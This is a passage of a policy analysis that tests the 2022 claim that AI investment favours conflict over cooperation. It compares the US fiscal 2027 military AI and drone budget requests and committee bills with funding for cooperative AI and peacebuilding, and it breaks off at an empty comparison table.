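# Is AI investment tilting toward conflict? The long-term impacts of AI on cooperation and conflict

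## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computing methods that let machines solve problems that previously required human thinking, such as interpreting a camera image, writing a paragraph or steering a robot through a task with many steps. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is the source of this definition. Armed forces want these methods for tasks from sifting surveillance data to scheduling repairs. Researchers have also proposed using them to help rivals understand each other, bargain and keep their promises.

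It is unclear which of these uses will matter more for war and peace, and governments have mixed views. The UN Secretary-General gathered the views of 31 member states, among others, for *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). Several states thought AI could calm a crisis by giving the people in charge a clearer picture of it. Several also worried about misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation (a step to more violent or wider conflict).

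Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, then researchers at the University of Cambridge, had given a gloomier answer three years earlier. In the conclusion of *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), they judged that AI capabilities that make conflict more likely and severe were getting more focus and investment than those that improve cooperation. From this they inferred that AI's long-term effect on cooperation and conflict was more likely to be negative. This report calls their view the 2022 claim.

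The claim combines a comparison of where effort was going in 2022 with a forecast that reaches a century ahead or more. Anyone with enough budget documents could in principle check the comparison, but deriving the forecast from it requires several further premises.

The paper is a literature survey. Clarke and Whittlestone read papers on AI's effects on society, picked out effects that might last, sorted them into five areas (science, cooperation, power, values, and "epistemics", meaning how people form beliefs and solve problems), and then read further on each. Their section on cooperation and conflict covers how AI could help rivals find common ground and how it could bring new weapons, automated mistakes and weaker deterrence. (Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain.) The section cites no spending figures and does not include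 spending among its open questions, which are about what cooperative systems people could build and what military decisions armies are likely to automate.

The section does show that the literature covers conflict more than cooperation. Clarke and Whittlestone remark that nobody had explored the cooperative uses in depth, and they take their handful of ideas from a single paper, while their pages on conflict draw on about ten works. This is some evidence about "focus", at least among scholars, but weak evidence about investment, because scholars may write more about danger than about peace regardless of where the money goes.

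### General purpose, dual-use, military, cooperative

Clarke and Whittlestone expect large effects from AI partly because they see it as a potential general purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology that spreads through a whole economy, as electricity and the steam engine did. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) list three characteristics of such a technology. First, it has great room for continual improvement. Second, it is pervasive, meaning that it has many different uses and that many different industries use it. Screws meet only the second of these conditions, because many industries use them but only to fasten things. Third, its benefits come mainly through changes in the technologies around it. For example, factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants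 so that each machine had its own motor.

Electricity also spread slowly through armed forces. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884, yet military uses were still growing in breadth and depth between the two world wars, in searchlights, naval wireless, submarine propulsion and the aiming of guns. Ding and Dafoe think AI will plausibly transform armed forces in a similar way. If they are right, today's AI investment may take decades to affect war, so seeing little effect in the first few years would be weak evidence that none is coming. They also argue that armed forces rely on civilian industry to advance such a technology. Money that a hospital or a phone company spends on AI can therefore end up strengthening an army without appearing in any defence budget.

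A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* explains that European Union export law applies the term to software and know-how as well as physical goods. Aircraft are an example, since similar engines power passenger planes and bombers. Ding and Dafoe point out that every general purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general purpose. They classify aircraft as dual-use but not general purpose because aircraft engines have a limited range of applications, though they acknowledge that some scholars disagree and that the boundary is fuzzy.

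Military AI is AI that armed forces build or buy. The category is much wider than weapons. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a US Defense Department news article, includes systems that help commanders make decisions. States told the United Nations about uses in logistics, procurement, training and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, for example, software forecasts which part of a truck will fail, and mechanics replace it before it does.

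Autonomous weapons are at the other end of the range. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), a handbook chapter, cites a UN account of fighting in Libya that describes the Kargu-2 drone as an autonomous weapon. It may have been the first one used in combat.

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, diplomats still disagree on whether the definition should include the word "lethal". They also disagree on whether a weapon must identify possible targets by itself, as well as select and attack them, to count. States that favour this stricter test, including India, Japan and Singapore, warn that a looser one could include guided missiles. The choice of definition changes how much of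 a given budget counts as spending on autonomous weapons.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave cooperative AI its name and scope. It defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Translation software that lets two delegations read each other's drafts would be an example. Or suppose one driver wants to cross several lanes, and a second would make room if she could be sure that the first would keep moving and not settle in front of her. A system that let the first driver make a believable promise to keep moving would leave both better off.

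Dafoe and colleagues ask for a narrow definition of "cooperative AI", so that the term does not cover everything that people call trustworthy or beneficial AI. A loose definition can also make spending on cooperation look larger than it is.

Neither category exactly matches the 2022 claim, which compares capabilities by their effects. States listed some uses of military AI that probably make nobody less safe, such as disposing of unexploded ordnance, search and rescue, and monitoring ceasefires. Some cooperative AI could do harm, since Dafoe and colleagues warn that skills useful for cooperation are close to those useful for coercing or excluding others. The use of a dual-use system can also change after the money is spent, since a model that translates a draft treaty can translate an intercepted message equally well. Knowing that a defence ministry paid for a system is therefore little help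 in judging whether the purchase makes war more likely.

### Likelihood and severity

Clarke and Whittlestone write about conflict becoming both more likely and more severe. Likelihood is the chance that a war starts or spreads in a given period, and severity is the harm a war does once it happens, which researchers usually count in deaths. In their handbook chapter, Whittlestone and Clarke attribute greater severity mainly to more lethal weapons. They say conflict becomes more likely for other reasons, because automated decisions leave people less room to step in and stop an escalation, and because AI may change what leaders stand to gain by attacking.

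A single capability can push the likelihood of war and its deadliness in opposite directions. More precise weapons might spare civilians, as some states hope, but they might also tempt leaders to use force sooner by making its consequences seem small. A frightening new weapon might deter attacks for years but make any war that did break out far deadlier. If *p* is the chance of a war in some period and *d* is the number of deaths if it happens, the expected number of deaths is *p* × *d*. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how this product changes.

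| Case | Chance of war in a decade | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new capability | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Precise weapons that leaders use more readily | 20% | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Terrifying weapons that deter | 2% | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |

In the second case, war is twice as likely but fewer people die in expectation. In the third, fear makes war one-fifth as likely, but the expected toll still doubles. To judge whether a system makes the world safer, we therefore need to know how it changes both the likelihood of war and the number of people a war would kill. A finding that it kills fewer bystanders per strike, or that it deters attacks, covers only one of these. Escalation is hard to fit into this scheme because it affects both. When a border clash grows into a general war, its spread counts toward the likelihood of war and the added deaths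 count toward its severity.

An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small wars from a remote chance of an enormous one. Either could produce an expected toll of 100,000, but their implications for the far future are very different.

### What "long-term" means

Clarke and Whittlestone use "long-term effects" to mean effects on the far future, roughly a hundred years from now and beyond, which many later generations would feel. They name four ways AI could have such effects.

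AI could change the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone find a germ deadly enough to kill several hundred million people. It could also change the chance that humanity goes extinct early. It could make lock-in more or less likely, where lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change and lasts extremely long, such as a totalitarian regime that uses technology to stay in power. Or it could alter the world's course in some other persistent way, called a "trajectory change", such as by ending all disease. Each of these effects could be good or bad.

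Most wars in history would probably not meet this standard. A war could kill a million people and still have no detectable effect a few centuries later. Even the first route depends on the assumption that a global catastrophe would have lasting effects. People might recover within a few generations, and counting the catastrophe as a far-future effect would then need further argument.

Clarke and Whittlestone suggest how smaller wars could also matter. Conflict erodes trust between states, and states that distrust each other are worse at preventing other disasters, so a limited war could raise the risk of a separate catastrophe. This mechanism seems plausible but is very hard to test, because the harm comes late and through a chain of other causes.

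### The four parts of the claim

The 2022 claim holds up as an argument only if four things are true, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. The money tilts: more of it goes to AI capabilities that worsen conflict than to those that improve cooperation. Government records bear on this, provided that nobody mixes up a budget request (what a government asks for), an appropriation (what the legislature grants) and an obligation (what a contract commits). So do the accounts of the foundations and public agencies that pay for cooperative work. If the tilt turned out to be imaginary, the argument would lose its premise, although AI could still make war worse for reasons unrelated to spending.

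2. The funded capabilities make war likelier or deadlier. Theories of why wars start and spread are relevant here, along with data on past arms build-ups, experiments that put AI models or people into simulated crises, and the record of AI in current wars. A large military budget that mostly bought better truck maintenance, or that deterred attacks without making the remaining wars much worse, would satisfy the first part and fail this one.

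3. The effects last. Nobody has a century of data on AI, so the evidence has to come from older cases in which weapons or wars did or did not leave a permanent mark, and from arguments about how lock-in could happen. This is likely to remain the least certain of the four. The harm from military AI could be real and large for the people living through it and still fade within a generation or two.

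4. Cooperative AI does not offset the harm. Experiments with AI as a negotiator or mediator bear on this, as do the tools that peacemakers already use. The ratio of the two budgets settles much less than it might seem to, because a dollar spent on one side need not do as much as a dollar spent on the other. Suppose a cheap system made verification possible for some arms treaty (verification is checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised), and that the treaty then kept a whole class of weapons out of service. Cooperation would have come out ahead on a small fraction of the money.

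## Budget records: what is being spent on military AI

The first part of the 2022 claim is that AI investment tilts toward conflict. The United States is a good place to start checking this, because the Pentagon publishes its budget in unusual detail. The figures are easy to misread, though, because some are requests rather than approved spending. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one office that works on autonomous systems, but by the end of November Congress had not passed a law providing the money.

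### From request to contract

A headline about "spending" can refer to money that has been requested, appropriated, obligated or paid out. A US president's budget request is not binding. An appropriation gives a department legal permission to commit money, and the department obligates that money by signing contracts. The Treasury pays it out later, as contractors deliver.

US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. When Congress has not finished its spending bills by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's levels.

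Most defence money is discretionary, which means Congress votes on it every year, and those bills normally need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. A process called reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending, which budget documents call mandatory, by simple majority, so a party that controls both chambers can act alone. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the defence money Republicans passed this way in July 2025 at about $157 billion. The Pentagon has until fiscal 2029 to legally commit it.

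The Pentagon has been slow to commit this money to contracts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes it for having obligated only half almost a year after the law passed, which would leave nearly $80 billion uncommitted. A large appropriation can therefore take years to reach a factory, and the Pentagon can sign large contracts in a year when Congress grants it little.

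### The 2027 request

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requested a total of $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Press reports often round this up to $1.5 trillion. The request consisted of $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion through reconciliation.

The most striking budget request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (some documents call it the Defense Autonomous Working Group), a small office that works with US special operations forces to test and evaluate autonomous systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the request was for about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government thought this was probably the largest one-year increase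 for any defence programme or office.

The group took over an earlier effort called Replicator, whose record gives reason to doubt that the group could spend such a sum quickly. Replicator planned to field thousands of systems by its target date but probably fielded hundreds, according to a Washington Times review cited by the trade publication DroneXL (2026). The exact number is classified.

Alongside the $54.6 billion, the Pentagon announced $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. The two figures overlap almost entirely, so adding them would count most of the money twice. The Congressional Research Service notes that nearly all the Drone Dominance money was in the mandatory request. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the group was to get $53.6 billion through reconciliation and about $1 billion through the ordinary budget.

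Comparing the whole sum with one year of earlier funding is also misleading. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes Drone Dominance as a "multi-year investment". If the Pentagon spread the money evenly over five years, the period it has to spend the 2025 reconciliation funds, it would spend about $10.7 billion a year, still nearly fifty times what the group had in 2026.

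The slides name five areas that the $53.6 billion would cover, without giving amounts. An unconfirmed breakdown of the total runs as follows:

| Area | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Logistics | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

A summary of the request that the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote for clients gives some independent support for the counter-drone figure. It lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and attributes $39.2 billion of that to Drone Dominance. Subtracting $39.2 billion from the $53.6 billion total leaves $14.4 billion, the counter-drone figure. The other four amounts therefore add up to $39.2 billion, but this doesn't show that each of them is right.

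The other very large item was computing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the administration wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, presumably data centres and their chips. This is about twenty times the $2.2 billion that Greenberg Traurig lists for research and development of AI techniques. The firm also lists $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, software that combines surveillance and targeting data so commanders can act on it faster.

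Drone Dominance and the computing money total $99.6 billion, nearly all of the $102.5 billion listed under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in the mandatory request. So almost everything that made the 2027 request look like a turning point for military AI depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill.

### Attack drones or counter-drone systems?

In its publicity, the Pentagon added another $20.6 billion to the $53.6 billion, for a total of just over $74 billion, which newspapers rounded to $75 billion. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told a budget briefing that this was the largest American investment ever in drone warfare and counter-drone technology (DefenseScoop, 2026). Press accounts have since described the $20.6 billion both as funding for attack drones and as funding for counter-drone systems. DroneXL, for instance, wrote that "the other half" of the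 $75 billion was for countering drones.

The $20.6 billion is for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", according to the Department of War's slides. This category includes one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on hitting a target; defences against small drones; Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters; and the MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft and can also do surveillance. Each press version therefore names only one item on this list. The counter-drone version also leaves out the counter-drone money inside Drone Dominance, and $20.6 billion is closer to a quarter of the total than to half.

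Greenberg Traurig's figures suggest how the confusion may have started. If the firm drew the boundary of autonomous systems where the Pentagon did, subtracting its $54.0 billion from the $74.2 billion total leaves $20.2 billion for counter-drone work under both headings. The request would then divide into roughly $54 billion and $20 billion whether sorted by programme or by purpose, and a reporter could easily confuse the two divisions. This is an inference that the Pentagon's slides don't confirm.

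On the same assumption, the $20.6 billion consists of about $14.8 billion for drones and other uncrewed systems and about $5.8 billion for defences against them.

### What Congress did with it

Hurst defended the use of reconciliation on practical grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the Pentagon used it for "a one-time plus up" and wanted more flexibility about when to obligate the money. Budget officials cited by CSIS also had a political motive, which was to fund Republican priorities without agreeing to matching increases for civilian programmes.

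Appropriators in both chambers, including Republicans, disliked the plan. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". In their explanatory statement, the Senate appropriators argued that manufacturers build new production lines only when they expect orders every year, so a single large payment gives them little reason to expand. They added that a continuing resolution extends ordinary appropriations but does not fund programmes that rely on reconciliation. Their main example was missiles, but the argument applies at least as well to cheap drones, which armies lose quickly and must keep replacing.

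Both committees wrote much smaller sums into their bills. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee approved its version in June by 34 votes to 27, on party lines. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises the draft that the committee's Republican majority released on 16 November. The table shows the amounts at each stage for the autonomy group and for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body.

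| Stage | Autonomy group | Counter-drone task force |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | $6.5 million (research and testing only) |
| Request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | $580.3 million (research and testing only) |
| House committee bill | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Senate committee draft | $3 billion added | $2 billion added |
| Law by 30 November 2026 | None | None |

The Senate draft provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about a twelfth of the $74.2 billion request. The two totals may not cover the same things, since appropriators could have counted uncrewed combat jets as aircraft, but differences in labelling can't explain a gap this wide. The balance between drones and counter-drone systems also differs from the request. House appropriators gave the counter-drone task force more than the autonomy group, and the senators set aside another $500 million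 for passive defences against drones at military bases.

The senators moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, but that can't have included all of the $46 billion for computing. New multiyear missile contracts take $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile shield $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. If all of that came from the reconciliation request, as the committee's description suggests, at most about $13 billion was left for everything else.

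*Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans had cut back their reconciliation plans before the November midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January, after which Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill alone. On 12 November President Trump again called for the full $350 billion, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum the minimum.

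Few people in Congress seem to expect the $350 billion defence reconciliation bill to pass. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said there was "no path forward on defense reconciliation" (Defense Daily, *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026, apparently relaying reporting by Breaking Defense). Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

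None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November either, and the stopgap then in force was due to expire on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A dispute over money for the war with Iran was holding up a deal. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as seemingly inevitable.

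Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the current stopgap largely keeps funding at 2026 levels. Unless Congress makes an exception, the autonomy group, for which the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion, is probably running near its old rate of $225.9 million a year, plus whatever it can draw from earlier laws. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that the risk of a stopgap lasting the whole year has risen, and the Pentagon already spent all of fiscal 2025 under one.

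A full-year bill would probably raise the figure. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* cites an unnamed person familiar with the planning who expects Democrats to accept a defence budget of around $1 trillion, including what the Pentagon needs to modernise. A budget of that size could easily fund a few billion dollars of drones, and the House and Senate committees have both proposed increases for the autonomy group. So the enacted amount for 2027 could easily be several times the group's 2026 funding but less than a tenth of the request.

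### Private investors

Private investment adds to government spending. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. She puts all private defence investment in 2025 at over $48 billion and attributes much of it to large funding rounds for companies working on AI and autonomous drones.

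These figures need some caution, and the doubling is probably a better guide than the exact amounts. Bego qualifies the $7.7 billion with "by some estimates". Her footnote cites a PitchBook report dated 5 August 2025, which can't have recorded investments made that October, so either she used a later update or some of the numbers are projections. "Defence technology" also includes companies whose products contain little or no AI.

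Adding private investment to the Pentagon's budget would count some of the same weapons twice. Investors pay a start-up to develop a drone because they hope an army will buy it, and the army's payments eventually repay them. Bego says the boom is largely due to the promise of high government spending, along with interest in what AI can do on the battlefield. If so, private investment should respond to news from Congress. The Hindustan Times reports that shares in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman fell in the week of the midterms, as investors lowered their expectations of military spending. But both are large, established manufacturers, and a week of their share prices doesn't show how much start-ups raised in 2026.

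The Pentagon also wants to act as an investor. Its mandatory request included $20 billion to support lending by its Office of Strategic Capital, which can draw on $200 billion of lending authority from the 2025 reconciliation law. It also included $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware, among many other things. Neither sum is specifically for AI, but if Congress approved them, some AI companies could receive government loans or investment that would not appear in any list of military AI contracts.

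Military and civilian companies have also become harder to tell apart. Bego describes large cloud providers such as Microsoft and Alphabet, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pursuing contracts with the Pentagon and allied defence ministries. Armed forces adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. They pay only for the adaptation and use, while civilian customers and investors have paid for most of the underlying model. Defence budgets understate military AI because of this reliance on civilian industry, which Ding and Dafoe describe.

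### Other countries

All the budget figures above are American, so they can't show whether spending tilts the same way elsewhere. Bego describes growing markets for dual-use and defence AI in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. She notes that world military spending has reached a level not seen since the early Cold War, with a growing share going to AI. This is decent evidence of the direction of spending, but it doesn't include a figure for any of these markets.

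Even a total for military AI spending could mislead, as Ukraine shows. Its forces have extensively used cheap, disposable drones and commercial systems such as the Starlink satellite network. A country that buys a few uncrewed jets can spend far more than one that fights with cheap machines, yet put much less autonomy on the battlefield.

China's military AI spending is even harder to estimate. Researchers have to rely heavily on the procurement notices its armed forces publish, which omit secret purchases and the work of state laboratories that never put out a tender. They also have to decide whether a drone with some image-recognition software counts as an AI purchase in full, in part or not at all. That choice could change the estimate severalfold. The American budget request, though published in detail, has the same problem of definition, so a ratio of Chinese to American spending would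 depend heavily on whether researchers had treated both countries alike.

### What the money would buy

The table sorts the American request roughly by function. It covers the $74.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, the $46 billion for computing, and the two smaller AI lines that Greenberg Traurig lists. The amounts for logistics, support and uncrewed systems are based partly on the unconfirmed breakdown of Drone Dominance, and the total is accurate only if the lines don't overlap.

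| Function | $ billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 46.0 | 37% |
| Uncrewed systems, for strike and other uses | 36.2 | 29% |
| Defence against drones | 20.2 | 16% |
| Logistics | 13.5 | 11% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 3% |
| Intelligence and command | 2.3 | 2% |
| AI research and development | 2.2 | 2% |
| Total | 124.7 | 100% |

Almost all weapons that attack people and equipment are in the second row. That row also includes the MQ-25 refuelling drone and presumably many machines that only watch or carry things, and the published lines don't list attack drones separately. The amount that clearly goes to attack weapons is therefore less than $36.2 billion, or 29% of the total, but how much less is unknown.

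Some of the remaining money would also help armed forces kill more effectively. The intelligence row includes Maven and the Joint Fires Network, and a main purpose of both is to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it. Logistics keeps attack drones supplied. Computing is the largest row and the hardest to classify, since the same data centre could run both a targeting model and a payroll system. The share of the $124.7 billion that counts as making war deadlier ranges from less than a third, if only weapons are included, to nearly all of it, if the count includes anything that strengthens an army.

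The total is also a poor measure of AI spending. The Pentagon's category combines "autonomous and remotely operated" systems, and a drone that a soldier steers by radio need not contain any AI. Only some of the autonomous systems would count as autonomous weapons. The table also leaves out AI in programmes that the Pentagon lists elsewhere. The $47 billion munitions request includes what officials call "advanced autonomous munitions systems", and the $20 billion for cyber operations and the $75 billion for space very likely include AI. Including this spending could raise the strike share considerably.

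Very little of the spending in this table is close to becoming law. The sums appropriators have written down are in the single-digit billions, and a larger share of that money is for stopping drones. For the 2022 claim, the request is good evidence of what the US administration wants but weak evidence of what the country is spending. The appropriators' smaller figures still amount to a real increase, and they are the ones to compare with funding for cooperation.

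## Budget records: what is being spent on cooperation, and whether the two can be compared

The House committee's 2027 bill contains about $2.4 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and the Senate committee's contains about $6.2 billion. Funding for cooperative AI is in the millions. A British programme, probably the largest with a published budget, has nearly £50 million over its lifetime. But most AI investment goes to civilian companies whose products serve both armies and peacemakers, so it is hard to say how far AI investment as a whole favours conflict.

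### Grants and public research programmes

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a nonprofit that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It started with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has spent its endowment slowly. The list of grants it published in December 2024 has twelve entries, which total about $2.7 million, £176,000 and €172,000, or roughly $3.1 million at $1.30 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro. That is about a fifth of the endowment, though the foundation also runs summer schools and fellowships, and the list may omit recent grants.

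The grants mostly support basic research. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University received $500,000 to study the game theory of cooperation between advanced machines. Another $450,000 went to testing how language models negotiate with people and whether the models deceive them. None of the twelve summaries mentions war or diplomacy between states, so even this money bears on the 2022 claim only indirectly.

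The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants in 2024, according to its *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. In June 2026, it opened a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers researchers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million each to study the dangers of interactions among many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces the same fund, so adding the two announcements together would count the money twice.

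The British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a larger programme of its own called *Scaling Trust*. It has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check each other's conduct on behalf of the people they work for. Teams can apply for £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Up to £10 million of the programme's budget is for an "Arena", where competitors will test such agents against each other. ARIA planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

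Scaling Trust is the best-funded example of cooperative AI here, but it targets agents that handle ordinary business. Two companies' agents might use its tools to agree on a delivery contract without revealing trade secrets. The same methods might one day help two governments check compliance with a treaty, but ARIA doesn't list that among the programme's aims.

Funding for cooperative AI has still grown quickly from almost nothing. In 2022, when Clarke and Whittlestone published their survey, only two of the foundation's listed grants were running, and together they paid roughly $200,000 a year. The sums above now come to about $33 million a year if ARIA spends its money evenly over three years. Other funders were surely active in 2022, so the true growth is slower than these figures suggest, but it is probably still faster than the growth in what Congress has granted for military AI.

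### Verification, diplomacy and mediation

Nobody seems to have published a total for research on verifying AI agreements. The lack of money matters more if the problem is solvable, and there is some reason to think it is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware.

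Some of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that can prove what their owners are using them for, lists four development projects, including a sealed enclosure that shows whether anyone has tampered with the chip and a processor that outsiders could trust to report on the computations it oversees. A funder could commission either of these without waiting for a treaty.

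Diplomacy is even harder to see in budgets. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. It was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. A working hotline might be among the most valuable forms of cooperation on AI, yet it would cost little more than staff time and a secure connection.

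Mediators have started to pay for AI too. The Innovation Cell, a unit in the UN's political department, has used machine translation and text-sorting software in mediation work in Libya, Yemen and several other countries. In November 2024 the nonprofit Conflict Dynamics International launched Akord AI, an assistant for peacebuilders working on Sudan. Both examples come from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026), which estimates that documented "AI for Peace" programmes are a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than frontier AI investment.

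The institute's comparison behind that estimate mixes some organisations' annual budgets, other projects' cumulative funding, one year of private investment in the United States, and the maximum value of the Pentagon's contract for Maven, the targeting and surveillance software. The Maven maximum, roughly $1.3 billion, covers several years and may never be spent in full. These differences are too small to reverse the gap, but they could easily make it several times larger or smaller.

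Peter Quaranto, a former US official now at the University of Notre Dame, writes for the Kroc Institute that AI tools for peace need "significantly more financial support". This is an advocate's judgement, and he doesn't estimate how much would be enough.

### Peace and military budgets in general

The gap between military and peace spending is much older than AI. World military spending came to $45.23 trillion between 2002 and 2024, while donors gave $446.8 billion in peace-related aid, just under 1% as much. Ryan (2026), who helped edit the UN publication these figures come from, reports them in *Why Peacebuilding Stays Underfunded* and warns that the two categories are not fully comparable. Military spending includes the defence of a country's own territory, but the aid figure excludes much of what countries spend on preventing conflict at home.

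The Institute for Economics & Peace puts spending on peacebuilding and peacekeeping in 2025 at $49.2 billion, or 0.5% of military spending. The share is so low partly because the institute adjusts military spending for purchasing power, since a dollar hires more soldiers in a poor country than in a rich one. This brings the military total to $9.5 trillion. *What is the Global Peace Index?*, on the institute's website Vision of Humanity, gives an unadjusted total of $2.9 trillion. If the $49.2 billion is also unadjusted, the share is about 1.7%. The world therefore spends between about $60 and $200 on armed forces for every dollar on peacebuilding and peacekeeping, depending on the method.

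Some funding for peace is shrinking. According to the UN Peacebuilding Fund's *PBF 2025 annual narrative report* (2026), donors gave the UN's main fund for preventing conflict $132.3 million in 2025, down 8% from 2024 and well below the $180 million of 2020. UN member states have also agreed to pay the fund $50 million a year in compulsory contributions for five years from 2025. If they pay in full, its annual income will return to about its 2020 level, before adjusting for inflation. The number of peacekeepers has fallen further. Just under 79,000 people were serving in international peace operations at the end of 2025, the fewest in at least 25 years, according to AFP's *Global tension, funding woes threaten peacekeeping missions* (2026).

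### Working out the ratio

A ratio of military to cooperative AI spending needs a yearly figure for each side. Three definitions of cooperative AI give very different totals.

- **Strict:** the Cooperative AI Foundation's new grants in 2024 (£657,000, or about $0.9 million) plus the whole $10 million fund of 2026. Total: about $11 million.
- **Middle:** the strict total plus a third of ARIA's £50 million, or about $22 million a year. Total: about $33 million.
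- **Broad:** the middle total plus $109 million for AI in peacebuilding and $93 million for public-interest AI grants. Total: about $235 million.

The $109 million is a guess. It is three orders of magnitude smaller than American private investment in AI in 2024, which was $109 billion. The Institute for Economics & Peace may have meant that each programme is that much smaller, or that all of them together are.

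The $93 million certainly overstates spending on cooperation. It includes the $75 million that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave in 2025, some of it for farming advice and medical relief, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). The other $18 million is for the grants announced in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, some of which support journalism and higher education. Little of this money has much to do with conflict, but excluding it could define cooperation so narrowly that the comparison would be guaranteed to show a tilt toward conflict.

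For military AI, the low version includes only the Pentagon's autonomy group, the middle version includes all drones and counter-drone systems, and the high version adds computing, command software and AI research. In the "committee bills" column, the low figure is the House committee's $1 billion for the autonomy group, and the middle figure is the Senate draft's $6.2 billion. The high figure adds up to $13 billion that the Senate draft left for everything else it moved out of the reconciliation request. The high figure is a ceiling because the $13 billion may include some of the same drones and many things that aren't AI.

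| Version | Military, request | Military, committee bills | Cooperative | Ratio, request | Ratio, committee bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
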